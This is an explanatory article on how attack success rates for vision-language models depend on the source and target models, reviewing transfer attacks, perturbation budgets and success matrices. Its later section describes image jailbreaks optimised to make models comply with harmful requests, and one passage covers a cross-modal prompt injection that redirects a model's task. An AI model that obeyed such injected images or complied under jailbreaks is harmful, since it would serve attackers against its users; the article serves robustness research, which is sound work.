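# Robustness evaluation of vision-language models: why attack success rates depend on the source and target models

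## What do "source model", "target model" and "attack success rate" mean?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a machine-learning model that takes images and text as input. Some VLMs score how well a picture and a sentence match, which is useful for image search. Others write text about a picture, such as a caption or the answer to a question. Like other neural networks, VLMs can fail on deliberately altered inputs, even when the change is too small for a person to notice. Researchers measure this weakness by attacking the models. They alter ordinary images or sentences to cause a mistake, then count how often the mistake occurs.

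Testers usually need access to a model's internals to work out an effective alteration, but they often lack that access for the model they want to test. In that case, they craft the alteration on one model, called the source model (or surrogate, in many papers), and try it on another, called the target model (or victim). The attack success rate (ASR) is the percentage of attacked inputs on which the target fails, as defined by the test. An ASR therefore describes a pair of models under particular test conditions, not the target alone.

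### Two kinds of vision-language model

CLIP is the simplest of the models that match images with text. It has one encoder for images and another for text, each a network that turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes CLIP's training as raising the similarity between the embeddings of a matched image and caption and lowering it for mismatched ones. ALBEF and TCL, two other matching models, also have separate encoders but add a third, multimodal encoder that merges the two embeddings into one. Zhang, Yi and Sang (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, called the CLIP design "aligned" and the ALBEF design "fused". More recent work, such as *Towards Highly Transferable Vision-Language Attack via Semantic-Augmented Dynamic Contrastive Interaction*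 (2026), calls them "alignment-based" and "fusion-based".

The designs handle image-text retrieval differently. In this task, the model has to find the right caption for an image or the right image for a caption. CLIP ranks all candidates by embedding similarity only. ALBEF and TCL use that similarity to pick a shortlist, which the multimodal encoder then scores and ranks. An attack on ALBEF or TCL can therefore succeed either by pushing the right answer off the shortlist or by lowering its rank within it.

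In *Set-level Guidance Attack*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested ALBEF, TCL and two versions of CLIP. ALBEF and TCL have the same architecture but different training objectives. The two CLIPs have different types of image encoder, a transformer and a convolutional network. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) also used these four models as both sources and targets, and added several text-generating models as targets.

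The usual open example of a text-generating VLM is LLaVA, which *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced. It has three parts. A vision encoder, here a CLIP model, turns the image into feature vectors. A projector maps those vectors into the space in which the language model represents words. The language backbone, here a model called Vicuna, reads the projected image features together with the user's text and writes a reply. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, write the whole chain as

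$$y = L(M(f(I)),\,T_{\text{prompt}})$$

where $f$ is the vision encoder, $M$ the projector, $L$ the language backbone, $I$ the image and $T_{\text{prompt}}$ the text that comes with it. The later LLaVA-1.5 keeps this plan, with a CLIP encoder for 336-pixel images and a 7-billion-parameter Vicuna, according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026).

*From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) explains that LLaVA's developers kept the CLIP encoder frozen while they trained the projector and parts of the language model. That CLIP model is public, so anyone can get an exact copy of LLaVA's first component. This makes it harder to distinguish between attacking a model directly and attacking it from outside.

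### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input that stays close to an ordinary one and makes the model go wrong. In the notation of Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a model $f$ classifies the clean image $x$ correctly as $y$, and the attacker looks for an altered image $x'$ with

$$f(x') \neq y \quad\text{and}\quad \lVert x' - x \rVert_p \le \epsilon .$$

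$\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. Most VLM studies use the maximum norm ($p=\infty$), under which the budget limits the change to each pixel separately. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets each value change by at most 8 steps, or about 3% of the range. For text, the budget is the number of words that may be altered. Zhang and colleagues (2022) and Lu and colleagues (2023) both allowed one.

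Image budgets vary up to eightfold between these studies. Those two groups used 2/255, *Grounding-Driven Attack* uses 8/255, and Wang and colleagues use 16/255. The same figure can also mean different things. In *Grounding-Driven Attack*, 8/255 is the average allowance per pixel. The method gives a larger allowance to the regions that matter most for the caption and a smaller one to the background, so its formula allows some pixels to change by more than 8/255. This is a somewhat different test from one that applies 8/255 as a uniform cap.

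To find $x'$, testers treat the attack as an optimisation problem. They choose a loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets worse, and search for the permitted image that makes it as large as possible. The standard search method is projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made popular:

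$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L})\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x \mathcal{L}$ gives the direction to change each pixel to increase the loss. PGD takes a small step of size $\alpha$ in that direction, uses the projection $\Pi$ to bring any pixel outside the budget back within it, and repeats. Matching models don't predict class labels, so in 2022 Zhang and colleagues used a loss that measures how far the altered image's embedding is from the clean image's.

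To check how well PGD finds the worst cases, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, so they conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would not do significantly better. They granted that isolated worse cases might exist, and their experiments used classifiers of handwritten digits and tiny photographs, which are very different from modern VLMs. PGD has nevertheless become the default attack, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) calls it the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences.

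### Access and goals

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target's weights and computes the gradient on the target itself, so the source and target are the same model. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the gradient on a different model, the source, and sends the resulting image to the target. In a query-based attack, the attacker submits many variants of an input to the target and uses the replies to decide what to change next. Some query-based attacks need the target's numerical scores, while others need only its final answer.

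Papers often call both transfer and query-based attacks "black-box", which can mislead because a transfer attacker may get a single try at the target, while a query-based attacker may get thousands. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Pang and colleagues, 2023) combines the two. It crafts an image on a source model, then refines it by sending randomly nudged copies to the target and estimating a gradient from the replies. The combined attack did better than transfer alone, but its score is not a transfer result because the attack also relies on queries to the target.

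LLaVA's frozen encoder creates a borderline case. If a tester crafts an image on CLIP alone and tries it on LLaVA, the attack counts as a transfer attack because the tester crafted the image without using LLaVA's projector or language backbone. Yet the source may be identical to the part of LLaVA that processes the image. Zhang and colleagues (2026) call such attacks encoder-based and point out that most earlier studies assumed the target's encoder was identical or very similar to the source. When reading a transfer result on a text-generating VLM, it therefore helps to check which encoder the target contains.

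Attacks also differ in their goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong output, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives a specific output the attacker chose in advance. ("Targeted" here does not refer to the target model.) Targeted attacks are much harder to transfer between models. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) found that untargeted examples transferred readily between image classifiers, but targeted examples made with the methods of the time almost never produced the chosen label on a second model.

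With a VLM that writes sentences, a targeted attack seldom produces the chosen text word for word, so evaluators have to decide how close a reply must be to count as a success. Zhao and colleagues reported a similarity score between the model's reply and the chosen text instead of a yes-or-no verdict. *SGHA-Attack* (2026) gives two success rates for every attack, labelled "fool" and "target". Apparently, the first counts any wrong reply and the second counts only the intended one. For the simplest version of its attack on LLaVA, the "fool" rate was 67.7% and the "target" rate was 27.6%. For the full version, the rates were 99.6% and 96.4%, so there is no fixed way to convert one rate into the other.

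### The formula for attack success rate

Let $D_T$ be the set of test inputs that the target $T$ handles correctly before any attack. Then

$$\mathrm{ASR}(S,T,a,m,\epsilon,c) = \frac{1}{|D_T|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_T} \mathbb{1}\big[\,c(T(x'),y)\,\big], \qquad x' = a(S,x,y;\,m,\epsilon).$$

Attack method $a$ uses source $S$ to turn each clean input $x$ into an altered input $x'$. It is allowed to change modality $m$ (the image, the text or both) within budget $\epsilon$. The target $T$ processes $x'$, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ adds 1 if the output meets the success criterion $c$ and 0 otherwise. In a white-box attack, $S = T$. An ASR is underspecified unless the paper reports all six arguments ($a$, $S$, $T$, $m$, $\epsilon$ and $c$).

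The restriction to $D_T$ excludes mistakes the target would have made without the attack. Suppose a target gets 800 of 1,000 clean images right, and an attack makes it get 200 of those 800 wrong. The attack success rate is 200/800, or 25%. If the tester instead counts errors over all 1,000 images, and the target still gets the original 200 wrong, the rate is 400/1,000, or 40%.

Published results may be partly inflated in this way. The formula in Wang and colleagues counts every altered image that the target gets wrong. Their glossary requires the clean image to be one that neural networks can classify, but doesn't specify which network. Two of their attacks, both crafted on the same source, have success rates of 36.5% and 84.7% on an ordinary classifier. On a classifier with adversarial training, meaning it was trained on attacked images, the rates are 39.7% and 43.6%. Because the stronger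 attack raises the rate so little on the second classifier, many of the counted successes there seem to be errors it would make without an attack, although the paper's figures can't confirm this.

The criterion $c$ varies with the task. In retrieval, an attack usually counts as successful if the right item no longer ranks first, which papers label R@1. Under the stricter R@10, the right item must drop out of the top ten. In the 2022 experiments of Zhang and colleagues, one white-box attack on ALBEF scored 64.8% under R@1 and 43.2% under R@10 on the same photographs. For classification and question answering, the 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues counts correct answers that become wrong. Captions have no single correct answer, so the study uses another VLM to judge whether the attack worked, which makes the ASR depend on the judge as well.

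### The source-target matrix

If a tester varies only the two models and keeps the attack, modality, budget, criterion and test inputs fixed, the results form a grid with one row per source and one column per target. The diagonal cells, where the source and target are the same model, show white-box rates, and the rest show transfer rates. Liu and colleagues published an early grid like this in 2016 for five image classifiers, and Lu and colleagues later produced one for ALBEF, TCL and the two CLIPs.

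The 2016 grid reports accuracy after the attack, so lower numbers mean more successful attacks. For example, ResNet-152 correctly classifies 39% of the images crafted on GoogLeNet, which corresponds to an ASR of 61%. The subtraction is valid because Liu and colleagues used only images that all five classifiers got right before the attack. This also gives every cell the same denominator. Otherwise, each target would have its own $D_T$, and two columns might differ partly because they cover different images.

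The following grid is invented. It has two sources, A and B, and three targets.

| Source (invented figures) | Target A | Target B | Target C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% (white-box) | 40% | 10% |
| B | 25% | 98% (white-box) | 35% |

A tester who has only model A to craft attacks with finds that they succeed 40% of the time on model B and 10% on model C, and might well report that C resists nine attacks in ten. A second tester, who has only model B, gets 35% on C and 25% on A, and would rank C as the weaker of the two. Model C is the same in both tests, and both testers measured correctly. Their mistake is to treat the result from one source model (a single row of the table) as a description of the target model (the whole column).

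Averaging C's column gives 22.5%, but that figure depends on which sources were tested. Adding a third source that transfers badly would lower the average without any change in C. The highest rate in the column is more informative because an attacker with these sources can already achieve it. An attacker who can try the images from both sources succeeds on at least 35% of inputs, and on 45% if the two sources never succeed on the same inputs.

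The grid has no row for C, so nobody has attacked C with its own gradients. The two white-box rates in the grid, 95% and 98%, give little reason to expect C's rate to stay at 35% under such an attack. A low white-box rate would also need checking, since some defences only disrupt the gradients that the attack relies on. Outsiders cannot produce this row for a closed model because they do not have its weights, so every published rate for such a model comes from another source model or from queries.

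## How much does the rate change with the pair of models?

In *Grounding-Driven Attack*, Zhang and colleagues used the same method to attack LLaVA from four image encoders. The attack succeeded in 55.4% of cases when they crafted it on CLIP-L/14, the type of encoder that LLaVA contains, and in 19.6% when they crafted it on DINOv2-B, a less closely related encoder. When they kept CLIP-L/14 as the source and changed the target, the success rate of another method, VT-Attack, ranged from 27.6% to 99.8%.

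### One target, several sources

The study's main test is captioning. Zhang and colleagues sampled 1,000 photographs from Flickr30k, a collection of captioned pictures, altered them with 100 steps of PGD and a budget of 8/255, and asked the target to describe each one in a sentence. A second VLM, the judge, was given the clean photograph and the target's caption for the altered version, and was asked whether the caption could reasonably describe the photograph. Each "No" counted as a success for the attack. On a sample of 100 captions, pairs of candidate judges agreed in 84% to 98% of cases, so using a different judge could change a success rate by several percentage points.

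The table below gives the attack success rates for captioning on LLaVA-1.5 for four methods. The attack by Cui and colleagues makes the image's features less similar to those of its caption. Attack-Bard moves the image's features away from those of the clean image, and VT-Attack disrupts both individual patches of the image and its overall meaning. GDA is the study's own method.

| Source encoder (target: LLaVA) | Cui and colleagues | Attack-Bard | VT-Attack | GDA |
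|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-L/14 | 41.8% | 38.4% | 46.0% | 55.4% |
| CLIP-B/16 | 28.4% | 21.0% | 28.4% | 36.6% |
| SigLIP | 19.8% | 24.6% | 28.4% | 34.2% |
| DINOv2-B | 16.0% | 16.4% | 19.2% | 19.6% |

The weakest method with CLIP-L/14 as the source succeeds more often (38.4%) than the strongest method with any other source (36.6%). The source also matters more than the budget. Doubling the budget to 16/255 raises GDA's rate from 55.4% to about 66%, or roughly 11 points, whereas switching from CLIP-L/14 to the smaller CLIP-B/16 lowers it by 19 points. With DINOv2-B, which was trained on images without text, the rates of all four methods are within four points of each other. A tester who had only that encoder would conclude that LLaVA resists four attacks in five and that the choice of method hardly matters.

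The real gap between sources may be larger than the table suggests. The captioning rate includes every "No" from the judge, but LLaVA presumably gets some captions of unaltered photographs wrong too, and the study doesn't report how often. If no attack improves its captions, this background rate is at most 16.0%, the lowest figure in the table, but it could be close to that. Most of the "successes" from DINOv2-B would then be ordinary captioning mistakes.

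Comparisons across the columns are less reliable. In the CLIP-B/16 row, VT-Attack and Cui and colleagues' method have the same success rate and the same six similarity scores, so one of the entries is probably a copying error. GDA also has an advantage because it can change some pixels by more than 8/255. With the same cap on every pixel, its success rate from CLIP-L/14 is 48.8%, and its lead over VT-Attack shrinks from 9.4 points to 2.8. Neither problem affects the drop in GDA's success rate from the top of its column to the bottom.

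Two other experiments with a fixed target used whole models as sources instead of bare encoders. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) tested OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. The attack inserted an altered patch into the image instead of faintly changing the whole image. OpenVLA completed 68.75% of simulated tasks without an attack. Patches from Prismatic-7B, the VLM from which OpenVLA descends, reduced the completion rate to between 33.2% and 41.4%, depending on the loss. Patches from LLaVA-1.5 reduced it to about 44%, and patches from PaliGemma-3B had little more effect than random patches.

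*A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation* (2026) uses Qwen2.5-VL as the fixed target, and the altered image is meant to make it carry out a different task from the one the user asked for. Its predecessor, Qwen2-VL, was the best source, with a success rate of 20.59%. InstructBLIP and two versions of MiniGPT-4 reached between 8.82% and 10.78%. These percentages match 21 and 9 to 11 successes out of 102, so Qwen2-VL's roughly twofold advantage may rest on about ten cases. Even Qwen2-VL was a poor substitute for the target itself, since the same method reaches 99.24% in a white-box test.

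In all three experiments, the source most closely related to the target worked best.

### One source, several targets

Zhang and colleagues also ran their attacks from CLIP-L/14 against six open text-generating models. Besides captioning, they used two tasks with known answers: sorting small CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes, and answering questions about text in pictures (TextVQA). They sampled 1,000 items for each and kept the budget at 8/255. In the last two columns, the arrow points from the rate on unaltered images to the rate under VT-Attack.

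| Target | Its vision encoder | Captions, VT-Attack | Captions, GDA | Classification | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | CLIP-L/14 | 46.0% | 55.4% | 7.2 → 64.2% | 51.2 → 61.6% |
| OpenFlamingo | CLIP-L/14 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 54.0 → 100.0% | 90.0 → 98.2% |
| BLIP-2 | EVA-CLIP | 27.6% | 38.6% | 28.4 → 82.8% | 88.8 → 91.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | its own | 31.4% | 39.0% | 9.6 → 47.0% | 19.4 → 55.6% |
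| InternVL3 | InternViT | 31.6% | 41.2% | 17.2 → 61.8% | 41.6 → 56.6% |
| Kimi-VL | MoonViT | 28.2% | 33.2% | 13.4 → 53.0% | 8.0 → 54.2% |

On captions, VT-Attack's success rates on the four targets with a different type of encoder from the source are within four points of each other. The rate on LLaVA is about 15 points higher, perhaps because its encoder is similar to the source's. Encoder type does not explain why the rate on OpenFlamingo is another 54 points higher, since OpenFlamingo and LLaVA have the same type of encoder.

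OpenFlamingo and LLaVA caption clean photographs about equally well. The similarity between the CLIP embeddings of a caption and its picture, a standard score of how well they fit, averages 0.319 for OpenFlamingo and 0.315 for LLaVA. VT-Attack lowers it to 0.192 for OpenFlamingo but only to 0.303 for LLaVA. A difference between the two encoders may partly explain this. If the source was the standard CLIP-L/14 and not the 336-pixel version in LLaVA-1.5, it may have matched OpenFlamingo's encoder exactly and LLaVA's only roughly. Either way, knowing the type of encoder isn't enough to predict the rate.

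The last two columns show how much the background rate can distort a comparison between targets. The study's stated metric counts only correct answers that become wrong, so unaltered images should score zero. They score higher, so the figures appear to be plain error rates. On questions about text, LLaVA's rate under attack (61.6%) is higher than Kimi-VL's (54.2%), but LLaVA already got 51.2% wrong without an attack, against 8.0% for Kimi-VL. If we assume that wrong answers stay wrong, VT-Attack made about 21% of LLaVA's correct answers wrong and about 50% of Kimi-VL's. The same correction for the classification task gives 61% for LLaVA and 46% for Kimi-VL. Which of the two is more robust therefore depends on the task, even with the source, method and budget fixed.

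The ranking of the targets can also change with the source. Schlarmann and Hein's attack, also in the study, uses a complete VLM as its source instead of an encoder, and Zhang and colleagues crafted it on BLIP-2. It succeeded on 84.4% of captions from BLIP-2 itself (a white-box result), 59.4% from OpenFlamingo, and 23% to 28% from the other four models. BLIP-2 had the highest rate of the six under this attack but the lowest under VT-Attack, at 27.6%. The method changed along with the source, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it shows that the VT-Attack rate was a poor measure of BLIP-2's general robustness.

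In a smaller experiment, *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) tests encoders on their own and reports success rates of 82% on CLIP-L/14, 52% on EVA-CLIP, 45% on SigLIP and 39% on InternViT. It describes these figures as preliminary and rounded. CLIP-L/14 also ranks highest in the captioning results, but the order further down differs. Under VT-Attack, InternVL3, which contains InternViT, has a slightly higher rate than BLIP-2, which contains EVA-CLIP.

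Attacks crafted on a different source model again had widely varying success rates. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction*, crafted images on ALBEF and asked five text-generating models to describe them within 50 words. They used CLIP, rather than a judge, to measure the similarity between the caption and the picture, and counted a success if the similarity fell below the target's average on unaltered images. They also computed a second rate by applying the same series of thresholds, from 0.20 to 0.40, to every target and averaging the results.

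| Target (source: ALBEF) | Rate with the target's own threshold | Average rate over common thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 10.5% | 51.3% |
| Qwen2-VL | 30.8% | 49.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.4% | 37.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.5% | 35.5% |
| Claude-3.5 | 67.7% | 51.0% |

BLIP-2 looks by far the most robust of the five targets in the first column and the least robust in the second. Neither column is a sound basis for ranking them. If the threshold is the average score for unaltered images, roughly half of the captions should fall below it without any attack, so it is hard to see how only 10.5% of BLIP-2's captions could fall below it after one. The second rate doesn't account for how far the scores fell, so a target whose captions always score low will look vulnerable. Both columns are more useful for comparing two attacks on the same target. On BLIP-2, for example, the first rate was 10.5% with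 the new method and 3.7% with an earlier one.

### The matrix for ALBEF, TCL and two CLIPs

Yu and colleagues also published complete matrices of attack success rates for the four matching models that Lu and colleagues used: ALBEF, TCL, the transformer CLIP (CLIP-ViT) and the convolutional CLIP (CLIP-CNN). These measurements are much cleaner. The attack changes the image by at most 8/255, in eight steps, and replaces one word of the caption. It succeeds if the correct match loses first place (R@1), and the rate excludes items that the target model got wrong before the attack. The table shows the rates on Flickr30k when the task is to find the right caption for an image.

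| Source | ALBEF | TCL | CLIP-ViT | CLIP-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | 100.0% (white-box) | 97.7% | 70.1% | 70.9% |
| TCL | 93.4% | 100.0% (white-box) | 68.1% | 69.4% |
| CLIP-ViT | 61.5% | 65.0% | 100.0% (white-box) | 83.0% |
| CLIP-CNN | 50.2% | 59.1% | 70.9% | 100.0% (white-box) |

The success rate from ALBEF to TCL is doubtful because it is 97.7% in the main results but 91.9% in two other tables, for what appear to be the same settings. The other cells in that row agree across all three tables.

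These rates come from the study's strongest method, and weaker attacks leave much larger gaps between pairs. When Yu and colleagues ran Lu and colleagues' set-level guidance attack on the same models, the success rate from ALBEF was 87.4% on TCL but 37.1% on CLIP-ViT, and the rate from CLIP-CNN was 15.4% on ALBEF. The attack's four white-box rates were all between 99.8% and 100%. A strong attack brings the transfer rates closer together partly because none can exceed 100%.

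#### Transfer is not symmetric

Transfer depends on more than how alike two models are, because in the matrix the success rate between two models usually changes with the direction of the attack. Attacks from ALBEF succeed on 70.9% of CLIP-CNN's items, but attacks from CLIP-CNN succeed on only 50.2% of ALBEF's. The four models form six pairs, and in five of them one direction is stronger by 3 to 21 points. The same directions are stronger on MSCOCO, a second collection of captioned photographs, so the differences are unlikely to be an accident of the test images. In the sixth pair, ALBEF and TCL, which have the same architecture, the stronger direction depends on which of the two figures for ALBEF to TCL is right. On MSCOCO, this pair's rates are almost equal (95.2% and 95.5%).

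The imbalance can be larger for other models. *MissClick* (2026) tested UGround and OS-Atlas, two models that look at a screenshot and work out where to click. With one method, 54.72% of attacks from UGround succeeded on OS-Atlas, compared with 14.16% in the other direction. With a second method, the rates were 38.56% and 17.01%, so the first method did better only from UGround to OS-Atlas. Targeted attacks were also uneven, though the rates were low, at 8.71% and 3.37% for the more successful method.

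Attacks can transfer better in one direction than the other, even between two sizes of the same model. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) measures transfer between ten image encoders on 1,000 images. It reports similarities between embeddings, not success rates, and higher values mean better transfer. The value is 0.38 from the small DINOv2 to the large one, but 0.12 from the large to the small. It is 0.10 from CLIP-L/14 to the small DINOv2 and 0.25 in the other direction. Similarity may have a different scale in each encoder, so the comparison between CLIP and DINOv2 is less certain than the one between the two sizes of DINOv2.

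So if attacks from model A rarely work on model B, a tester can't assume that attacks from B rarely work on A.

#### No source is best for every target

A matrix could be asymmetric simply because some models are good sources and others are easy targets. In that case, testers could use the best source for every target.

The results of Yu and colleagues support this only in part. CLIP-ViT is a better source than CLIP-CNN against both ALBEF and TCL, by 11 and 6 points, and ALBEF and TCL are nearly interchangeable as sources against the two CLIP models. But the best source depends on the target. It is TCL for ALBEF, ALBEF for TCL, and CLIP-ViT for CLIP-CNN. Against CLIP-ViT, the three sources are within three points of each other, and CLIP-CNN is narrowly the best, although it is the worst source against ALBEF and TCL. It loses that lead with GLEAM, another attack in the same study, where both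 ALBEF and TCL are better sources against CLIP-ViT.

The ten-encoder matrix in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* shows the same pattern with more models. No encoder is the best source for more than two of the other nine. A version of CLIP-B/32 has the best average as a source but scores only 0.12 on the large DINOv2, compared with 0.51 for the medium DINOv2. The study also tested pairs of encoders as sources against three commercial models, and the best pair for one model was not the best for the other two.

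#### The pair has an effect of its own

To separate the influence of the source, the target and the pair, one can write the rate as a sum:

$$r_{ST} = \mu + a_S + b_T + p_{ST}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average rate, $a_S$ is the advantage of source $S$ over the average source, and $b_T$ is how much easier target $T$ is to attack than the average target. The last term, $p_{ST}$, is what remains for that pair. If it were zero for every pair, changing the source would shift the rate by the same amount on every target.

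Four transfer rates from the matrix of Yu and colleagues are enough to test whether the pair matters beyond the separate effects of source and target. When the source changes from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT, the rate on TCL falls by 33 points, from 97.7% to 65.0%, while the rate on CLIP-CNN rises by 12 points, from 70.9% to 83.0%. If the source and target effects simply added together, the two changes would be equal, but they differ by 45 points. Each of the four rates is therefore about 11 points from the best additive fit. This distance is still about 10 points with the lower figure for ALBEF to TCL, and it is between 6 and 7 points on MSCOCO.

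CLIP-CNN looks more robust than TCL when ALBEF is the source model, but less robust when CLIP-ViT is the source. The 100% limit on attack success rates can't explain this reversal, because it can shrink the differences between targets but can't change their order.

The matrix covers only four models from two families, so the pair effect may just be that sources work better against targets from their own family. The ten encoders show the same reversal between families. The small DINOv2 is a better source than the LAION-trained CLIP-B/32 when the target is the medium DINOv2 (0.45 vs. 0.18), but a worse one when the target is OpenAI's CLIP-B/32 (0.32 vs. 0.58).

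The effect of the model pair also depends on what the attacker changes. Yu and colleagues included BERT-Attack, which replaces a word and leaves the image unchanged. Almost all of the variation in its success rate comes from the target model. Across the four source models, the rate stays between 30.6% and 33.6% on CLIP-CNN and between 8.7% and 12.0% on ALBEF.

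## When do image jailbreaks fail to transfer?

Image jailbreaks are images optimised to make a VLM comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. They transfer much less reliably than attacks that spoil a caption or a search result, which often work on at least some models other than their source. In 2024, two research groups independently found that image jailbreaks almost never worked on a second model.

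Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) ran the larger of the two studies, *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, with more than 40 open VLMs. They had good reason to expect transfer. Other researchers had already jailbroken VLMs with images in white-box attacks, and had shown that adversarial images transfer between image classifiers and text jailbreaks between language models.

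### The design of the search

Most of the models came from Prismatic, a suite of VLMs that share LLaVA's three-part design but differ in vision encoder, language backbone and training data, so Schaeffer and colleagues could change one part of a model and keep the rest. They trained 18 more with newer backbones, including Llama 3 and Gemma. These were small models from 2024 or earlier, mostly with backbones of 2 to 13 billion parameters. Some of the backbones had received safety training as language models, but the Prismatic VLMs received none after their developers added the image components.

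Each image had to be universal, meaning that one image should work with any harmful request. It started as random noise or an ordinary photograph, and the method set no perturbation budget, so the result could look like anything. The search minimised the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(I) = -\sum_{n}\sum_{k}\log p_k(r_n \mid q_n, I)$$

where $I$ is the image, $q_n$ a harmful request, $r_n$ a harmful answer written in advance, and $p_k$ the probability that source model $k$ gives that answer. The requests and answers came from three collections. Two had 416 pairs for the search and 104 for testing, and the third had about 48,000 and 12,000.

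Schaeffer and colleagues scored the images in two ways. The first was cross-entropy, the same loss computed on the test pairs. It is quick to calculate but does not capture replies that are just as harmful in different words. The second was a rating of each reply by a language model, Claude 3 Opus, from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful and useful to someone with harmful aims), rescaled to 0–100%. The researchers also tried two harmful-text classifiers, LlamaGuard 2 and the HarmBench classifier, but dropped both because the results often didn't match their own reading of the replies.

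The judge's score isn't an attack success rate, because a score of 50% could mean either that half the replies were fully harmful or that every reply was partly harmful. However, Schaeffer and colleagues did account for the background rate by also scoring the replies to each starting image before the attack.

### One source model, then eight

In their first experiment, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues crafted jailbreak images on 30 models, one model at a time. The conference version of their study (2025) lists 28 models from Prismatic or its training code, plus DeepSeek-VL and Qwen-VL. Every attack succeeded on its source model, usually in fewer than 500 steps, whether or not the language backbone had received safety training.

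The same 30 models served as targets, which gives up to 870 ordered pairs of different models. The group found no transfer in any pair, even when they changed the starting image or the collection of requests, or when the source and target shared a vision encoder or a language backbone.

In the captioning tests on LLaVA, by contrast, attacks transferred better when the source model had the same type of encoder. But those attacks only had to make the description wrong. A jailbreak has to make the language backbone write a particular kind of answer, which is closer to a targeted attack and so harder to transfer. A shared encoder type can therefore help an attacker cause wrong descriptions without making a jailbreak more likely to succeed.

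Attacking several models at once often improves transfer between classifiers, so Schaeffer and colleagues next searched for images that would jailbreak every model in a source ensemble. They built three ensembles of eight VLMs each. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its ensemble, even on requests not used in the search, but failed on every model outside it.

Jailbreaking eight models at once took about as many steps as jailbreaking one, and the loss ended at the same level. Optimization continued to 50,000 steps, long after the source models had been jailbroken, but the images still did not transfer. Stopping too early is therefore unlikely to explain the failure.

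### Exceptions among near-copies

The group then tested for transfer where it should be easiest, between models that started out identical and differed in only one detail of their training. The models had the same CLIP encoder, Vicuna backbone and random initial projector values. The source model was trained in a single stage, with one pass through its data. Images crafted on this model scored about 87.5% when tested on it.

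| How the target's training differed | Judge's score without the attack | Judge's score with the source's image |
|---|---|---|
| One or two extra datasets | about 15% | 40% to 60% |
| Three passes over the data instead of one | about 30% | about 40% |
| Two training stages instead of one | – | no transfer |

On targets trained with extra data, the image kept roughly a third to three-fifths of its effect, assuming the source also started at about 15%. The replies from these targets became more harmful, but cross-entropy fell only slightly, so the replies did not come much closer to the prewritten answers.

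For the second row, Schaeffer and colleagues tested checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved at different points in its training. The image worked best on the copies saved after 1.25 and 1.5 passes over the data, and its effect faded after two and three. At three passes, the score was about 10 points above the baseline. They also report that results on many of the VLMs vary by about 10 points in either direction because word choice is partly random, so the remaining effect may be noise. The 40% here is also much weaker evidence of transfer than the 40% in the first row, where the baseline was 15%.

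The third row is the most surprising because the image did not transfer at all, even though the source and target had identical parts and starting values. The source had one-stage training, in which developers train the projector and language backbone together from the start. The target had two-stage training, in which they first train the projector while the backbone stays fixed, then train both together. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that the projector is responsible, and later work has followed up that idea. The group reports the single-source test only from the one-stage model to the two-stage model. Transfer between other models often depends on the direction, so the reverse test could have come out differently.

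The last experiment used the nine models from these comparisons: the original, three with extra data, four later checkpoints and the two-stage version. Each model in turn served as the target for images crafted on one, two or all eight of the others. For every target except the two-stage model, transfer improved with the number of source models and came close to the maximum score with eight. Images did not transfer to the two-stage model even when they were crafted on all eight others.

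The number of source models cannot explain this success by itself, because eight varied models had produced no transfer. The number does seem to matter once the sources are similar to the target. The researchers had chosen pairs of models very similar to the target, so the six models they added to reach eight were mostly less similar, but the results still improved.

An outsider would rarely have such a collection. For example, when the target was the checkpoint at 1.5 passes, the sources included the checkpoints at 1.25 and 2 passes from the same training run, and developers seldom release those. More often, a company fine-tunes a public VLM (trains it further for its own purpose), and an attacker has the public original but no other related models.

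*Simulated Ensemble Attack* (2025) tested image jailbreaks on fine-tuned versions of Qwen2-VL. Ordinary jailbreaks rarely transferred between these versions. The study's own attack, crafted with access to only the original model, reached success rates above 86.5% on them, although its toxicity rates were only about 49.5%. The higher success rates came from a better attack, not from a change in the models' robustness.

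### A second null result, on Chameleon

*Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (Rando, Korevaar et al., 2024) reports the same result for Chameleon, a different type of VLM. Chameleon converts images into tokens, the units in which a language model processes text, and a single network trained on both images and text processes all the tokens together. It has no projector that feeds image features into an existing language model.

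The conversion rounds the image to a fixed set of tokens, and gradients can't pass through that step, so the group replaced it with a smooth approximation while crafting the images. They tried two approximations, the "embedding" and "1-hot" shortcuts, on 80 harmful requests. They used one judge model to identify unsafe replies and another to identify refusals. The table shows the share of requests that got unsafe replies when the group crafted a separate image for each request on Chameleon-7B.

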